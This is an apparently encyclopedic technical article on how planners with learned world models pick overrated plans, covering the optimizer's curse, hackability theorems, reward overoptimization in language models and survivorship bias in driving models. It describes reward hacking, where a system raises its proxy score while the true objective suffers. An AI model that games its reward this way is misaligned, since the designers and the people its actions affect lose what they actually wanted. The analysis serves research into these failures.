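# Reward-model exploitation in planning with learned models

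## How a planner with a learned model ranks plans

A robot that plans compares possible courses of action before it moves. Traditionally, it does this with equations of motion written by engineers. In planning with a learned model, a neural network called a *world model* replaces the equations. Engineers train it on recordings of robots' actions and their results until it can predict what follows from a sequence of actions. The planner is a search program that generates many action sequences, or *candidate plans*, and uses the world model to predict where each would lead. It then gives each predicted outcome a number, called the plan's *score*, and sends the plan with the best score to the motors. In systems where lower is better, the score is called the *predicted cost*.

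*Embodied AI Agents* (2025) cites a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Yann LeCun as a clear description of how such a system works. In that proposal, a world model predicts what would happen under each candidate plan, a cost module rates the predicted futures, and the system sends only the first step of the lowest-cost plan to the motors before planning again. The main attraction of this design is that a planner can take on a new task with the same world model, provided that someone supplies a new scoring function. A network that maps camera images straight to actions is limited to the tasks it trained on and perhaps some similar ones.

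### One planning step

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole procedure for a system whose design many later ones share. An operator gives the system a photograph of the goal, such as a T-shaped block in its target position, and a camera supplies a photograph of the current scene. DINOv2, an image network that other researchers had already trained, encodes each photograph as a grid of 14 by 14 patches with 384 numbers per patch. These numbers are the image's *representation*, or latent state, and the planner uses them instead of the pixels from this point on.

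Next the planner samples candidate plans, each a list of actions (motor commands) covering every time step up to a fixed horizon. To roll out a candidate, the world model predicts the next latent state from the current one and the first action, then uses that prediction and the second action to predict the state after that, and so on to the end of the list. Many of these models predict only one state for every block of five actions. No camera image corrects the predictions during the rollout, so an error in an early prediction becomes part of the input to the next. The planner then scores the final predicted state.

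A single batch of random candidates rarely contains a good plan, so the planner searches in rounds, usually with the *cross-entropy method* (CEM). CEM keeps a bell curve for every motor command at every time step, at first with mean zero and variance one, and draws a batch of action sequences from these curves. It rolls out and scores each sequence and keeps the best few (the "elites"). Then it moves each curve's mean to the elites' average, sets the curve's width to their standard deviation, and draws a new batch. With each round, the curves narrow around plans that score well. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) ran CEM with the settings supplied with two published world models: 300 sequences per round for 30 rounds, keeping the best 30 each time, for a total of 9,000 predicted futures per plan.

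CEM returns the mean of the elites from the last round. Zhang and Li (2026) point out in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* that the planner never scores this averaged plan. The average of a route to the left of a pillar and a route to its right leads into the pillar, though by the last round the elites are usually similar enough for the average to be sensible.

*Model predictive path integral control* (MPPI) runs similar rounds of sampling, but it weights each of the best candidates by an exponential of its score when averaging them. Candidates with better scores therefore have more influence on the next round, and a temperature setting controls how much more.

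The robot then carries out the start of the plan, takes a new photograph, and plans again from there. This is *replanning*, and control engineers call the whole loop model predictive control. The number of actions the robot executes before replanning is adjustable, and the robot arm in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) executes one action per plan. Replanning is slow because every new plan requires a full search. Zhou and colleagues needed 53 seconds on one graphics card for a search of 10 rounds with 100 samples each. They also found that replanning raised success rates considerably. On Wall, a simulated task in which an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms, the agent succeeded in 74% of trials when it followed a single plan to the end and in 96% when it replanned. On PointMaze, where a ball has to roll to a target, the figures were 80% and 98%. A new photograph can reveal that the last prediction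 was wrong, but replanning can't reveal that the score measures the wrong thing, because the next search uses the same score.

The method has changed little since. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) still uses CEM to minimize the distance to a goal image, executes the result, and replans until the robot reaches the goal or uses up its interaction budget.

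### Two common scores

DINO-WM ranks candidates by a distance:

$$C = \lVert \hat{z}_T - z_g \rVert^2$$

Here $z_g$ is the representation of the goal photograph, and $\hat{z}_T$ is the latent state that the world model predicts for the last time step, $T$. The hat marks a prediction. The double bars and the square denote the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in the two representations. The predicted cost $C$ is zero when the predicted ending matches the goal photograph exactly. V-JEPA 2-AC, the model behind the robot arm mentioned above, adds up absolute differences instead of squares.

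*What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies a family of such models called JEPA-WM. For models that also read the robot's own posture from its sensors, the cost is $L_{vis} + \alpha L_{prop}$, where $L_{vis}$ is the distance between images, $L_{prop}$ is the distance between postures, and $\alpha$ is a weight the designers choose to set how much posture counts. Terver and colleagues note that a cost could also use the predicted states along the way, but theirs uses only the last one, as do the other two. Two plans with the same predicted ending therefore get the same cost, whatever happens in between.

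Ranking plans this way is reliable only if nearby representations mean nearby outcomes. In *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026) give the example of handling objects, where success depends on the object's position and orientation relative to the goal. They warn that the planning cost may not reflect how close the object is to the goal position and orientation.

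The other common score adds up rewards. Hansen, Wang and Su (2022), in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control*, use it in a system called TD-MPC, which plans with MPPI:

$$\phi = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t R(z_t, a_t) + \gamma^H Q(z_H, a_H)$$

The planner prefers plans with a higher score $\phi$. $z_t$ is the predicted latent state at step $t$, and $a_t$ is the candidate plan's action at that step. $R$ is the *reward model*, a learned estimate of the reward for taking $a_t$ in $z_t$. $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps for which the planner adds up predicted rewards. $\gamma$ is a discount factor below one that makes later rewards count for less. The last term covers everything past the horizon, using the *value function* $Q$, a learned estimate of the total reward from the final predicted state onwards.

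The planner includes a value term because long rollouts take a lot of computation and short ones alone would ignore later rewards. Earlier planners also had such a term; TD-MPC's contribution was to train the world model and the value function together. Hansen, Wang and Su give the example of a simulated humanoid that has to run. Predicted rewards over the next few steps can guide its joint movements, while the value estimate can guide the direction of the run. However, every quantity in the formula except the actions, $\gamma$ and $H$ now comes from a trained network. $R$ is trained on the rewards the agent received, and $Q$ is trained partly on its own earlier estimates, so its errors can persist.

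In *TD-MPC2*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) kept the same score and trained a single agent with it on 80 simulated control tasks. According to *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026), the baseline planner in this family still uses MPPI with a learned terminal value, which is now the average of two value networks drawn at random from a larger set.

The two scores are related. The TD-MPC2 paper proposes that any metric of task completion, such as the distance between an observation and a goal in a learned representation, can be treated as a reward.

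### What the score stands in for

A score is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that a system optimizes in place of what its designers want.

The *true cost* of a plan is how far from success it ends when the robot executes it, so unlike the score, it can be known only after the robot has moved. Zhang and Li compute it by dividing the distance that a task's success test measures by the largest distance the test allows, so a plan succeeds exactly when its true cost is below 1. Tian and colleagues instead use the term for the planner's own objective, recomputed on the image that the simulator actually reaches. Their measure catches false predictions, but any flaws in the objective remain.

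The *success evaluator* checks whether an executed plan achieved the task. The planner has no access to this check and does not optimize it. In Zhang and Li's study, the success evaluator is the simulator's pass-or-fail test.

The designers' intention is usually wider than any test. In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) define a task as a goal together with constraints on how to reach it. They discuss a robot that has to find a cup, wash it and put it somewhere. They note that completing all the motions successfully does not establish that the cup is clean, because cleanliness needs its own observable criterion. Actual tests can be narrow in this way. In one of their simulated kitchens, Terver and colleagues count an object as placed when it lies within a set distance of its target position, regardless of what the arm knocked into on the way.

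### A robot carrying a cup

An invented example shows how these come apart. A robot holds a full cup two metres from a mark on a table, and a person stands close to the direct line. The designers want the cup on the mark and the person left alone. The search has produced four candidates:

- The first goes round the person, sets the cup down and takes 12 time steps.
- The second goes straight, brushes past the person, sets the cup down and takes 8.
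- The third goes round the person at a faster pace and halts after 7 steps, 10 centimetres short of the mark, with the cup still in the gripper.
- The fourth stays still.

Suppose the reward is one point for every 10 centimetres of progress towards the mark, minus half a point for every step in which the motors run. For simplicity, there is no discounting and the value term is zero. The first candidate then earns 20 − 6 = 14 points, and the second earns 20 − 4 = 16.

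For the distance score, suppose the camera looks down on the table and the operator took the goal photograph with the gripper still around the cup. The plans that finish the task release the cup and withdraw the arm, so the arm is in the goal photograph but not in their last frame. The plan that stops short ends with the arm in view, close to its position in the photograph. The success evaluator in the example passes a plan if the cup ends within 2 centimetres of the mark.

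| Candidate plan | Reward score (higher is better) | Distance score (lower is better) | True cost (success below 1) | Success evaluator | Wanted by the designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes safely | 14 | 0.15 | 0.5 | pass | yes |
| Finishes by brushing past the person | **16** | 0.15 | 0.5 | pass | no |
| Stops just short | 15.5 | **0.09** | 5 | fail | no |
| Stays still | 0 | 0.80 | 100 | fail | no |

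With the reward score, the robot brushes past the person, and the plan the designers want ranks third. With the distance score, the robot stops short, and the two plans that finish tie because the encounter with the person happens before the last frame. Both scores are reasonable, since progress minus effort is a natural thing to reward and a photograph is a natural way to state a goal. The evaluator is also flawed, because it passes the plan that brushes past the person. A contact sensor on the arm would fix the evaluator but wouldn't change either score.

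Errors can enter such a ranking at four points. The world model can mispredict, for example by showing the cup moving with the gripper when the gripper has closed on air. The reward model can give the wrong score to a correctly predicted state, for example by scoring a cup hovering near the mark as highly as a cup standing on it. The value function can overestimate the rewards that will follow the last predicted state. The designers can combine sound terms in bad proportions. In the example, a penalty of more than 1 point per step ranks stopping short first, and a penalty of more than about 2.7 ranks not moving first. Any step penalty keeps the safe plan out of first place, because it makes the same progress as the plan that brushes past the person but takes four more steps.

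Researchers have separate names for two of the ways a top-ranked plan can go wrong. *Reward hacking* is a gain in the proxy reward that comes with a loss in the true objective. For example, when the robot executes the plan that brushes past the person, it moves as predicted and earns its 16 points in reality, but the designers are still unhappy. Hansen and colleagues list this among the risks of TD-MPC2, writing that a misspecified task reward can lead to unintended outcomes that may be hard to anticipate.

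*Model exploitation* means choosing behaviour that looks good only because of errors in the world model. Tian and colleagues show a plan for the Wall task that the model predicts will reach the goal, but in the simulator the agent ends up on the wrong side of the wall.

A rough way to distinguish errors in the score from errors in the prediction is to execute the plan and recompute the score from what happened. If the score stays high but the result is bad, the fault lies in what the score measures, whereas a sharp drop in the score means the prediction was wrong. Some cases involve both errors, since a reward model can give a high rating to a predicted state that no real photograph would produce. Search makes both kinds of error worse, because a planner that keeps the highest-scoring candidates also tends to keep the overrated ones.

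## Why the best-scored plan is often an overrated one

When several options have uncertain estimated values, the one with the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* for decision analysis, where analysts estimate each alternative's value, such as a project's expected profit, and recommend the one with the highest estimate. The effect occurs even when the analysts are no more likely to overestimate an alternative than to underestimate it.

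### The optimizer's curse

A planner does the same with candidate plans. Write the score of plan $i$ as

$$s_i = v_i + e_i$$

where $v_i$ is what the plan is really worth and $e_i$ is the error in its score, whatever the source. Suppose that each plan's error averages out to zero. Let $w$ be the winner, the plan with the highest score, and let $b$ be the plan with the highest true value. The winner has the top score, so $s_w$ is at least $s_b$. Averaged over the possible errors, $s_b$ equals $v_b$, which means that the winner's average score is at least $v_b$. Its true value, on the other hand, can never exceed $v_b$, because no plan is worth more than the best one. With $E$ for the average,

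$$E[v_w] \le v_b \le E[s_w].$$

Each plan's score is unbiased before the choice, but choosing the highest score makes the winner's score too high on average, unless the scoring errors never change which plan wins.

Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give the size of the curse for three alternatives whose estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. If all three are equally good, the highest estimate is 0.85 too high on average. If their true values are 1 apart, the alternative with the highest estimate is the best one 73% of the time, and its estimate is still 0.54 too high on average. If they are 2 apart, the figures are 92% and 0.21. Because of a simulation mistake, the original article gave the last two overestimates as 0.22 and 0.05, which made the curse appear to shrink faster than it does as the true values spread apart.

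Planners compare many more than three alternatives. Take $N$ equally good plans whose errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The winner is now simply the plan with the largest error, $M$. For any positive number $\lambda$, $e^{\lambda M}$ is one term of the sum of all the $e^{\lambda e_i}$, so it can't exceed that sum. Each term of the sum averages $e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}$, a standard property of the bell curve. And because the exponential curve bends upwards, $e^{\lambda E[M]}$ is at most the average of $e^{\lambda M}$. Putting these together gives

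$$e^{\lambda E[M]} \le N e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E[M] \le \frac{\ln N}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\ln N}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$. This bound is about 3.4σ for the 300 candidates in one round of CEM and about 4.3σ for the 9,000 candidates in a full search. If the errors are independent, the actual averages are lower, roughly 2.9σ and 3.8σ. Thirty times as many candidates therefore add only about one σ to the overestimate.

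A plan can be greatly overrated and still be a good choice. In *Search or Scoring?*, a study of why planners with visual world models fail, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive a companion bound on the value lost by choosing the top-scored plan instead of the best one. Since the winner outscored the best plan, this loss, $v_b - v_w$, is at most the difference between their errors, $e_w - e_b$. On average, it is at most $2\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$. If good plans beat bad ones by 1 point and σ is 0.01, a planner choosing from 9,000 candidates loses less than 0.09 points on average.

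The σ in these formulas covers only the part of the error that differs between candidates. If a world model makes every outcome look worse by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change. Jia and colleagues measured this shared error by executing excerpts from recorded demonstrations and comparing predicted with real costs. It made up about half of the squared error on Metaworld, a simulated benchmark of robot-arm tasks, and 64% in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen. A world model's average prediction error can therefore overstate the damage to its rankings.

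### Equal and unequal errors

Suppose that before scoring, nothing distinguishes the candidates: their true values follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and all scores have independent errors with the same σ. Bayes' rule then gives the best estimate of a plan's true value:

$$E[v_i \mid s_i] = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(s_i - \mu)$$

Because the fraction is below 1, the formula moves every score towards the mean and lowers the highest score the most. Smith and Winkler propose corrections of this kind to prevent the disappointment. But the fraction is the same for every plan, so the order doesn't change and the plan with the highest score is still the best guess. A planner with errors like these would overestimate its chosen plan but would still be right to choose it.

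This changes when some kinds of plan have larger scoring errors than others. In the example of the robot carrying a cup past a person, with new numbers, safe plans go round the person and are worth 10 points, while unsafe plans brush past and are worth 8. The world model was trained on many trips without contact and few with it, so the score's error has a standard deviation of 1 for safe plans and 5 for unsafe ones. The score is correct on average for both kinds. One candidate in thirty is unsafe.

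| Candidates | Unsafe ones among them | Chance that an unsafe plan wins | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, at random | – | 3% | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 30 | 1 | 21% | 12.6 | 9.6 |
| 300 | 10 | 83% | 15.9 | 8.3 |
| 3,000 | 100 | over 99.9% | 20.5 | 8.0 |

With 300 candidates, the best-scored of the 290 safe plans typically gets about 12.9 points. An unsafe plan must be overrated by about 4.9 points to beat that. This is one standard deviation of the scoring error for unsafe plans, so at least one of the ten is usually overrated by that much. The others may score very badly, but the planner picks only the plan with the highest score. As the number of candidates grows, the chosen plan's score rises and its true value falls.

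Bayes' rule would correct this ranking. Suppose the designers knew only that plans of either kind are worth about 9 points, give or take 1. The rule would keep 1/2 of the amount by which a safe plan's score exceeds 9, but only 1/26 of that amount for an unsafe plan. A safe plan with a score of 12.9 would drop to about 11, and an unsafe plan with a score of 15.7 to about 9.3. This correction requires the size of the error for each kind of plan, which neither of the two common scores includes.

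The same pattern appeared earlier in language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), studied best-of-*n* sampling, in which a language model generates *n* answers and the one with the highest reward-model score is kept. Human labels would have been expensive, so the researchers used labels from a separate "gold-standard" reward model instead. As they optimized harder against the proxy reward model, the gold score rose to a maximum and then declined, which they called overoptimization. Reinforcement learning against the same proxy moved the language model further from its starting point for the same gain or loss, but the relationship between proxy score and gold score was similar. Larger language models overoptimized about as much as small ones. The decline requires errors that are larger for some answers than for others, or that produce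 extreme scores more often than a bell curve would. With equal bell-curve errors, the formula above implies that a higher score always means a higher expected value, so such errors can't explain the decline.

World models have errors of this uneven kind. Jia and colleagues note that σ grows with distance from the training data, and their measurements on Metaworld fit the curse. For each plan, they subtracted the predicted cost from the real cost, which is the planner's own cost recomputed on the image the simulator reached. A positive difference means the model made the plan look better than it was. The median was −0.58 for a plan known to solve the task and −0.23 for the recorded excerpt most similar to the task at hand, neither of which the model had selected. When the model selected the excerpt with the lowest predicted cost out of 100, the median rose to −0.14, and for the lowest-scoring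 of CEM's final candidates it was +0.29. So the model overestimated the cost of plans that had not been selected by score and underestimated the cost of the plan CEM ranked best. Selection isn't the only possible reason for the increase, because CEM's candidates also lie further from the recordings than the excerpts do.

### Why CEM breaks the assumptions

The bounds assume that the candidate plans are fixed before the model scores any of them. CEM instead draws each new round of samples around the best-scored plans of the previous round, some of which scored well because the model overrated them. Since a network usually makes similar errors on similar plans, the new round starts from a region that the model already overrates. The errors therefore affect which plans the search considers as well as which one it picks.

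An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a plan is a list of 50 numbers, that all plans are equally good, and that the model's error is proportional to the sum of the numbers, scaled so that the errors of the first random samples have standard deviation σ. CEM keeps the best 30 of 300 plans, whose errors average about 1.75σ, and moves the centre of its search there. It keeps a separate bell curve for each of the 50 numbers, and each curve hardly narrows because each number has little influence on the sum. The next round therefore adds almost another 1.75σ. After three rounds and 900 samples, the centre of the search has an error of about 5σ, already above the bound of 4.3σ for 9,000 fixed candidates. After ten rounds, the error is about 16σ. The example shows that $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ does not bound the error of a search that adapts. It doesn't predict the size of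 errors in a real task, where the error would not keep growing linearly and the true value would change as well.

CEM's adaptation can also reduce the overrating. By the last rounds the samples lie close together and share most of their error, so 9,000 candidates are equivalent to far fewer independent draws. Jia and colleagues therefore treat their bounds as hypotheses about CEM that need testing, and add that real errors don't average zero and aren't independent of the actions. Tian and colleagues did find that on some tasks a longer search replaced working plans with failing ones that scored better.

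If the origin of the candidates matters this much, the same world model should choose better from one source than from another. *CriticJEPA* (2026) tests this in AntMaze, a simulated maze task. The researchers executed eight candidates per source from each of 300 saved states. The sources included a gradient search through the world model, the recorded training data, and proposals made with the goal in view. The goal-directed proposals led to the best selected actions. The study separately measures how good the best candidate in the pool is and how much worse the selected one is. A good source has to do well on both measures, because even a perfect ranking is of little use if none of the plans makes progress.

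### Hackable rewards

The calculations so far depend on how large the errors are. Another line of theory is only about whether a proxy can ever rank two *policies* in the wrong order. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value, $J$, is the total discounted reward it collects on average.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ in the set under consideration such that

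$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Two reward functions are hackable if moving from some policy $\pi'$ to another policy $\pi$ raises the proxy reward $J_2$ but lowers the true reward $J_1$. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are *unhackable*, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward. A pair doesn't count if the policies tie under either reward function. The definition doesn't account for how bad the outcome is or how likely a planner is to find such a pair.

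Skalse and colleagues illustrate hackability with a cleaning robot. Cleaning the attic is worth 1 point, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, but the proxy gives 1 point for each room. Among the eight possible choices of rooms, this proxy is unhackable because two rooms are always worth more than one. If the kitchen is worth 3 points instead, the proxy becomes hackable because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

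Even the harmless version fails once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 1 on the proxy and is really worth 2. Always cleaning the attic, and also cleaning the bedroom on a random one day in five, scores an average of 1.2 on the proxy and is really worth 1.3, so the proxy ranks the worse policy first.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Suppose two reward functions are unhackable and neither is constant. Then some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. A robot could toss a weighted coin at the start to decide which of these two policies to follow. Some weight matches the value of any given policy $\pi$ under the true reward, and a possibly different weight matches its value under the proxy. If the two weights differed, a weight in between would do better than $\pi$ under one reward function and worse under the other,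 which would be an inversion. The weights must therefore be equal for every $\pi$, so the two reward functions rank all policies identically. A proxy that isn't constant and doesn't reproduce the true ranking is therefore hackable.

A *stationary* policy chooses actions based only on the current state, so a policy that remembers a coin toss isn't stationary. For stationary policies, Skalse and colleagues reach the same conclusion whenever the set contains an *open* region, meaning a policy together with all policies whose action probabilities differ slightly from its own. A policy's value is the sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the rewards. Each reward function therefore has one fixed direction of improvement in the space of these counts. If the directions of the two reward functions differ, a small step can raise one value and lower the other. Leaving out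 bad policies doesn't help, because the set of all policies within a small distance of the optimum still contains an open region, as does the set of all nearly deterministic policies.

If the set of policies is finite, there is a proxy that differs from the true reward and can't be hacked, though designers still have to find it. If we gradually change the true reward function into its negative, every ranking of policies must reverse, and two policies must tie before they can change places. At the first tie, the reward function gives equal scores to two policies that the true reward ranks differently, but it hasn't reversed any ranking, so it can't be hacked.

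### Exploitable world models

Bhamidipaty and colleagues, in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), carry the definition over to predictions. They keep the reward function fixed and compare two transition models, which give the probability of each next state after each action. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the true one and $\mathcal{T}'$ the learned one. The pair is *exploitable* if there are two policies with

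$$J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi) > J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\mathcal{T}'}(\pi') > J_{\mathcal{T}'}(\pi).$$

A planner that trusts the learned model would then choose $\pi'$, although $\pi$ is better in reality.

The argument with the coin works here without change. The argument for stationary policies needs a new proof, because a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards but depends on transition probabilities in a more complicated way. Bhamidipaty and colleagues start from the fact that the value is a ratio of polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. At each policy, they compare the direction that improves the value fastest in reality with the direction that improves it fastest in the learned model. If the two directions differ anywhere in an open region, a small step from there produces an inverted pair. If they agree throughout the region, they agree everywhere,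 because the behaviour of such a ratio in a small region determines its behaviour elsewhere. The learned model and reality then rank all policies identically. So on any set of policies that contains an open region, every learned model that ranks policies differently from reality is exploitable, provided that neither ranking is all ties. The proof covers reward hacking as a special case.

When the set of policies is finite, a reward function can rank them differently from the true reward and still be safe, but the same is not always possible for a world model. Designers can negate or rescale a reward function, which makes the gradual reversal possible. A transition model has no negative, because probabilities must stay between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Bhamidipaty and colleagues give a counterexample with two states and three policies. One policy earns a point at every step, another never earns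 any, and the third earns points in only one of the states. The third policy ranks in the middle whatever the transition probabilities are, so only one ranking is possible and no safe model can differ from the truth in its ranking.

The paper introduces this result by stating that exploitation "persists even in finite policy sets", which is stronger than what the counterexample proves. All models in the counterexample agree, so none of them can be exploited. The counterexample shows only that a safe and different model does not always exist. The authors leave open whether some reasonable condition would guarantee one, and they suspect that no simple condition does.

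If a wrong world model ranks $\pi'$ above $\pi$ although $\pi$ is really better, some wrong reward function produces the same ranking even with perfect prediction. One such function sets the reward for each action in each state to how often $\pi'$ takes that action there minus how often $\pi$ does, with both counts taken in the real environment. Under this reward, $\pi'$ scores higher than $\pi$ in the real environment. This construction reproduces that one mistake, but not necessarily the world model's other rankings.

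Some scoring mistakes have no equivalent among prediction mistakes. Suppose the true reward function rewards pressing the left button and the proxy rewards pressing the right one, whatever state the robot is in. The pair is hackable, meaning that a change of plan can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. No wrong prediction could cause the same mistake, because neither reward depends on where the robot ends up. An engineer therefore can't assume that a better world model will remove every scoring mistake.

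### A safe horizon

Small inversions may not matter, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues also define a tolerant version. A pair of models is *ε-exploitable* if the true and the learned model disagree about two policies and each ranks its favourite ahead by more than ε. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest difference between the two models' predictions for any state and action, measured as total variation distance (the most by which they can disagree about the probability of any event). Exploitation beyond ε is then impossible as long as the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly the number of steps that count, is no longer than

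$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

With a tolerance of ε = 1 point, the maximum reward for a single step, the safe horizon is 11 steps when δ = 0.01 and about 33 when δ = 0.001. A simpler and slightly stricter rule is to keep the horizon below $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$, so planning twice as far ahead requires a model with a quarter of the error.

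The formula is exact in the sense that some pair of models just beyond the limit is exploitable. The paper's example, adapted to a robot, works as follows. The robot earns one point for every step it stays upright and can hold on to one of two rails. The left rail is safe, while the right rail carries a 1% risk of a permanent fall at each step. The world model swaps the two rails, so its probabilities are off by at most one percentage point. With γ = 0.99, holding the left rail is worth 100 points and holding the right rail about 50, and the world model reverses these values. The small error in each prediction produces a large error in the ranking because it recurs at every step.

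This guarantee is of little use for today's planners. δ is a worst case over all states and actions, so a model that is badly wrong in one rare situation has a large δ even if it is excellent on familiar scenes. Systems such as DINO-WM predict a single latent state instead of a probability distribution. If that prediction differs even slightly from the real state, δ is 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to $1+\varepsilon$ steps. The theorem also assumes a finite number of states, while the camera-based systems have continuous ones.

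### From existence to frequency

An inevitability theorem of this kind proves that a large set of policies contains an inverted pair, but not that a planner will choose the wrong member of it. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They argue that many inversions are harmless because they involve policies that score badly on the proxy and would be wonderful in reality, but that an agent is very unlikely to find. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to stumble on a way to solve climate change. They also cite 2022 experiments in which Pan and colleagues built proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and found that optimizing them led to reward hacking in five.

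The policies in the theorems also differ from the candidates a planner compares. Those in an open region choose their actions partly at random, whereas CEM and MPPI compare fixed lists of actions. The search compares finitely many lists, but it draws them from a continuous range and they can't be known in advance, so the results for finite sets don't apply directly either. The search may also miss the most overrated plans. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which describes a world model that plans with CEM, notes that CEM isn't guaranteed to find the plan with the best score and becomes harder to apply as the number of possible actions grows.

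How often a planner picks the wrong plan depends mainly on two things the definitions leave out: how large the errors are compared with the real differences between plans, and how many overrated plans the search reaches.

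## World models that predict success for failing actions

The optimizer's curse arises even when scores are right on average. Many world models are also biased toward predicting success for actions that actually fail. Even a perfect reward function can't correct this bias, because it scores the predicted outcome, not the real one.

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a study from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes a case in which a pedestrian dummy crosses in front of a research van and the planner can brake or drive on. For each option, a world model generates a video of the next four seconds, and a reward function rates the video for safety, progress and comfort. Driving on scores 0.75 and braking 0.59 with videos from Vista, a published driving world model, compared with 0.06 and 0.98 with videos from the study's own model. The reward function is the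 same in both cases, but only the study's own model predicts that the van will get dangerously close to the dummy.

Overlooking a danger also distorts the progress rating. This reward function favours slowing down if the world model predicts that continuing as before would lead to trouble, and otherwise favours covering distance. If the model overlooks the dummy, braking loses points for lack of progress.

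### Crashes missing from the training data

The study traces the problem to the recordings that driving models learn from. Crashes are rare on public roads, and nobody can safely stage them in large numbers. The drivers who collect the data also brake or swerve before most dangerous moments turn into crashes. The dangerous moments in the recordings therefore nearly always end safely, and the model learns what follows danger from these examples. The study calls this *survivorship bias*.

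To measure the bias, the researchers used 100 dashcam recordings from the MM-AU collection, all showing real crashes that involved the filming car. They started predictions about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before impact. The published models Vista and GEM and the study's own *neutral world model* each received one camera image and the car's actual path, but no information about how other road users would move. Annotators who couldn't see which model had produced a video judged whether it showed a collision.

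Vista and GEM predicted few of the crashes from any of the four starting points, though they predicted more from those closer to the impact. The table gives the share of predicted videos that show a collision, including for drives in which nothing happened.

| Recordings | Vista | GEM | Neutral world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 crashes, from 0.5 seconds before impact | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| 50 uneventful clips from MM-AU | 2% | 2% | 8% |
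| 100 uneventful clips from nuScenes, a dataset of city driving | at most 1% | at most 1% | at most 1% |

In nearly two-thirds of the crash scenes, Vista and GEM generated videos without a collision because the filming car left the path the researchers had specified, for example by stopping early, or because the gap between the vehicles stopped closing. In other videos, the other road user swerved or faded out of the picture. A car that leaves its specified path is a particular problem for a planner, because the score then applies to a different plan from the one the car would execute.

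The researchers built the neutral world model by training a general video generator on ordinary drives and 6,194 crash clips, giving extra weight to errors in the parts of the image that contain other road users. Crashes made up 41% of the training samples after the researchers repeated the clips with turns. The 8% rate on uneventful clips from MM-AU makes it unlikely that the model learned to expect a crash in anything that looks like footage from that collection.

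The car positions supplied in the crash test may still have helped the model. Each video covers about four seconds, and the models receive positions for four moments, the earliest about 0.8 seconds after the start. When the prediction starts half a second before impact, all four positions come from after the crash. A model trained on crashes could have learned that a car that suddenly stops has probably hit something. A planner's candidates contain no such clue, so tests in which the model helps to choose a plan are better evidence.

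NAVSIM is a benchmark that scores driving plans from 0 to 1 on recorded scenes. The researchers selected 200 scenes in which two driving systems proposed different plans, one scoring above 0.9 and the other below 0.2. Choosing between the plans using videos from the world model Vista gave an average score of 0.637, and using the neutral world model's videos gave 0.783. Always choosing the better plan would have given 0.959. These averages imply that Vista's videos led to the right choice in roughly 58–66% of the scenes and the neutral world model's in roughly 77–82%, compared with 50% for guessing.

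The other test used the van and the dummy. In each of six trials, the researchers picked five moments before the dummy started to cross, when the planner should drive on, and five during the crossing, when it should brake. With Vista, the planner chose correctly at every moment before the crossing but at only 30% of those during it. With the neutral world model, it chose correctly at 90% of the moments before the crossing and all of those during it, and its three mistakes were braking slightly too early. There were only six trials, and the moments within each trial resemble one another. The model also needs about 23 seconds to generate one video, which is too slow to control the van in real time.

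In both tests the planner compared only two ordinary plans, so Vista's mistakes can't come from a long search that turned up overrated ones.

### How a model can learn to ignore actions

Robot datasets have a similar gap, since they consist mostly of successful demonstrations and researchers often filter out the failures. In *MiraBench*, a benchmark for robot world models, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model trained on such data learns mainly which ending usually follows from a scene, and that the actions change its prediction only slightly. For example, if the first image shows a gripper above a cup, the usual ending is a lifted cup.

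Fitting the training data doesn't rule this out, as Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove for a simple case in *World Models Dream of Success*. Suppose that a dataset contains only one action for each scene $x$, and call that action $\pi(x)$. Let $f(x,a)$ be any predictor of whether action $a$ will succeed in scene $x$. Now define a second predictor that receives only the scene:

$$h(x) = f(x, \pi(x))$$

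$h$ and $f$ make the same prediction on every recording in the dataset, so they have the same training error. The data therefore give no reason to prefer the predictor that takes actions into account.

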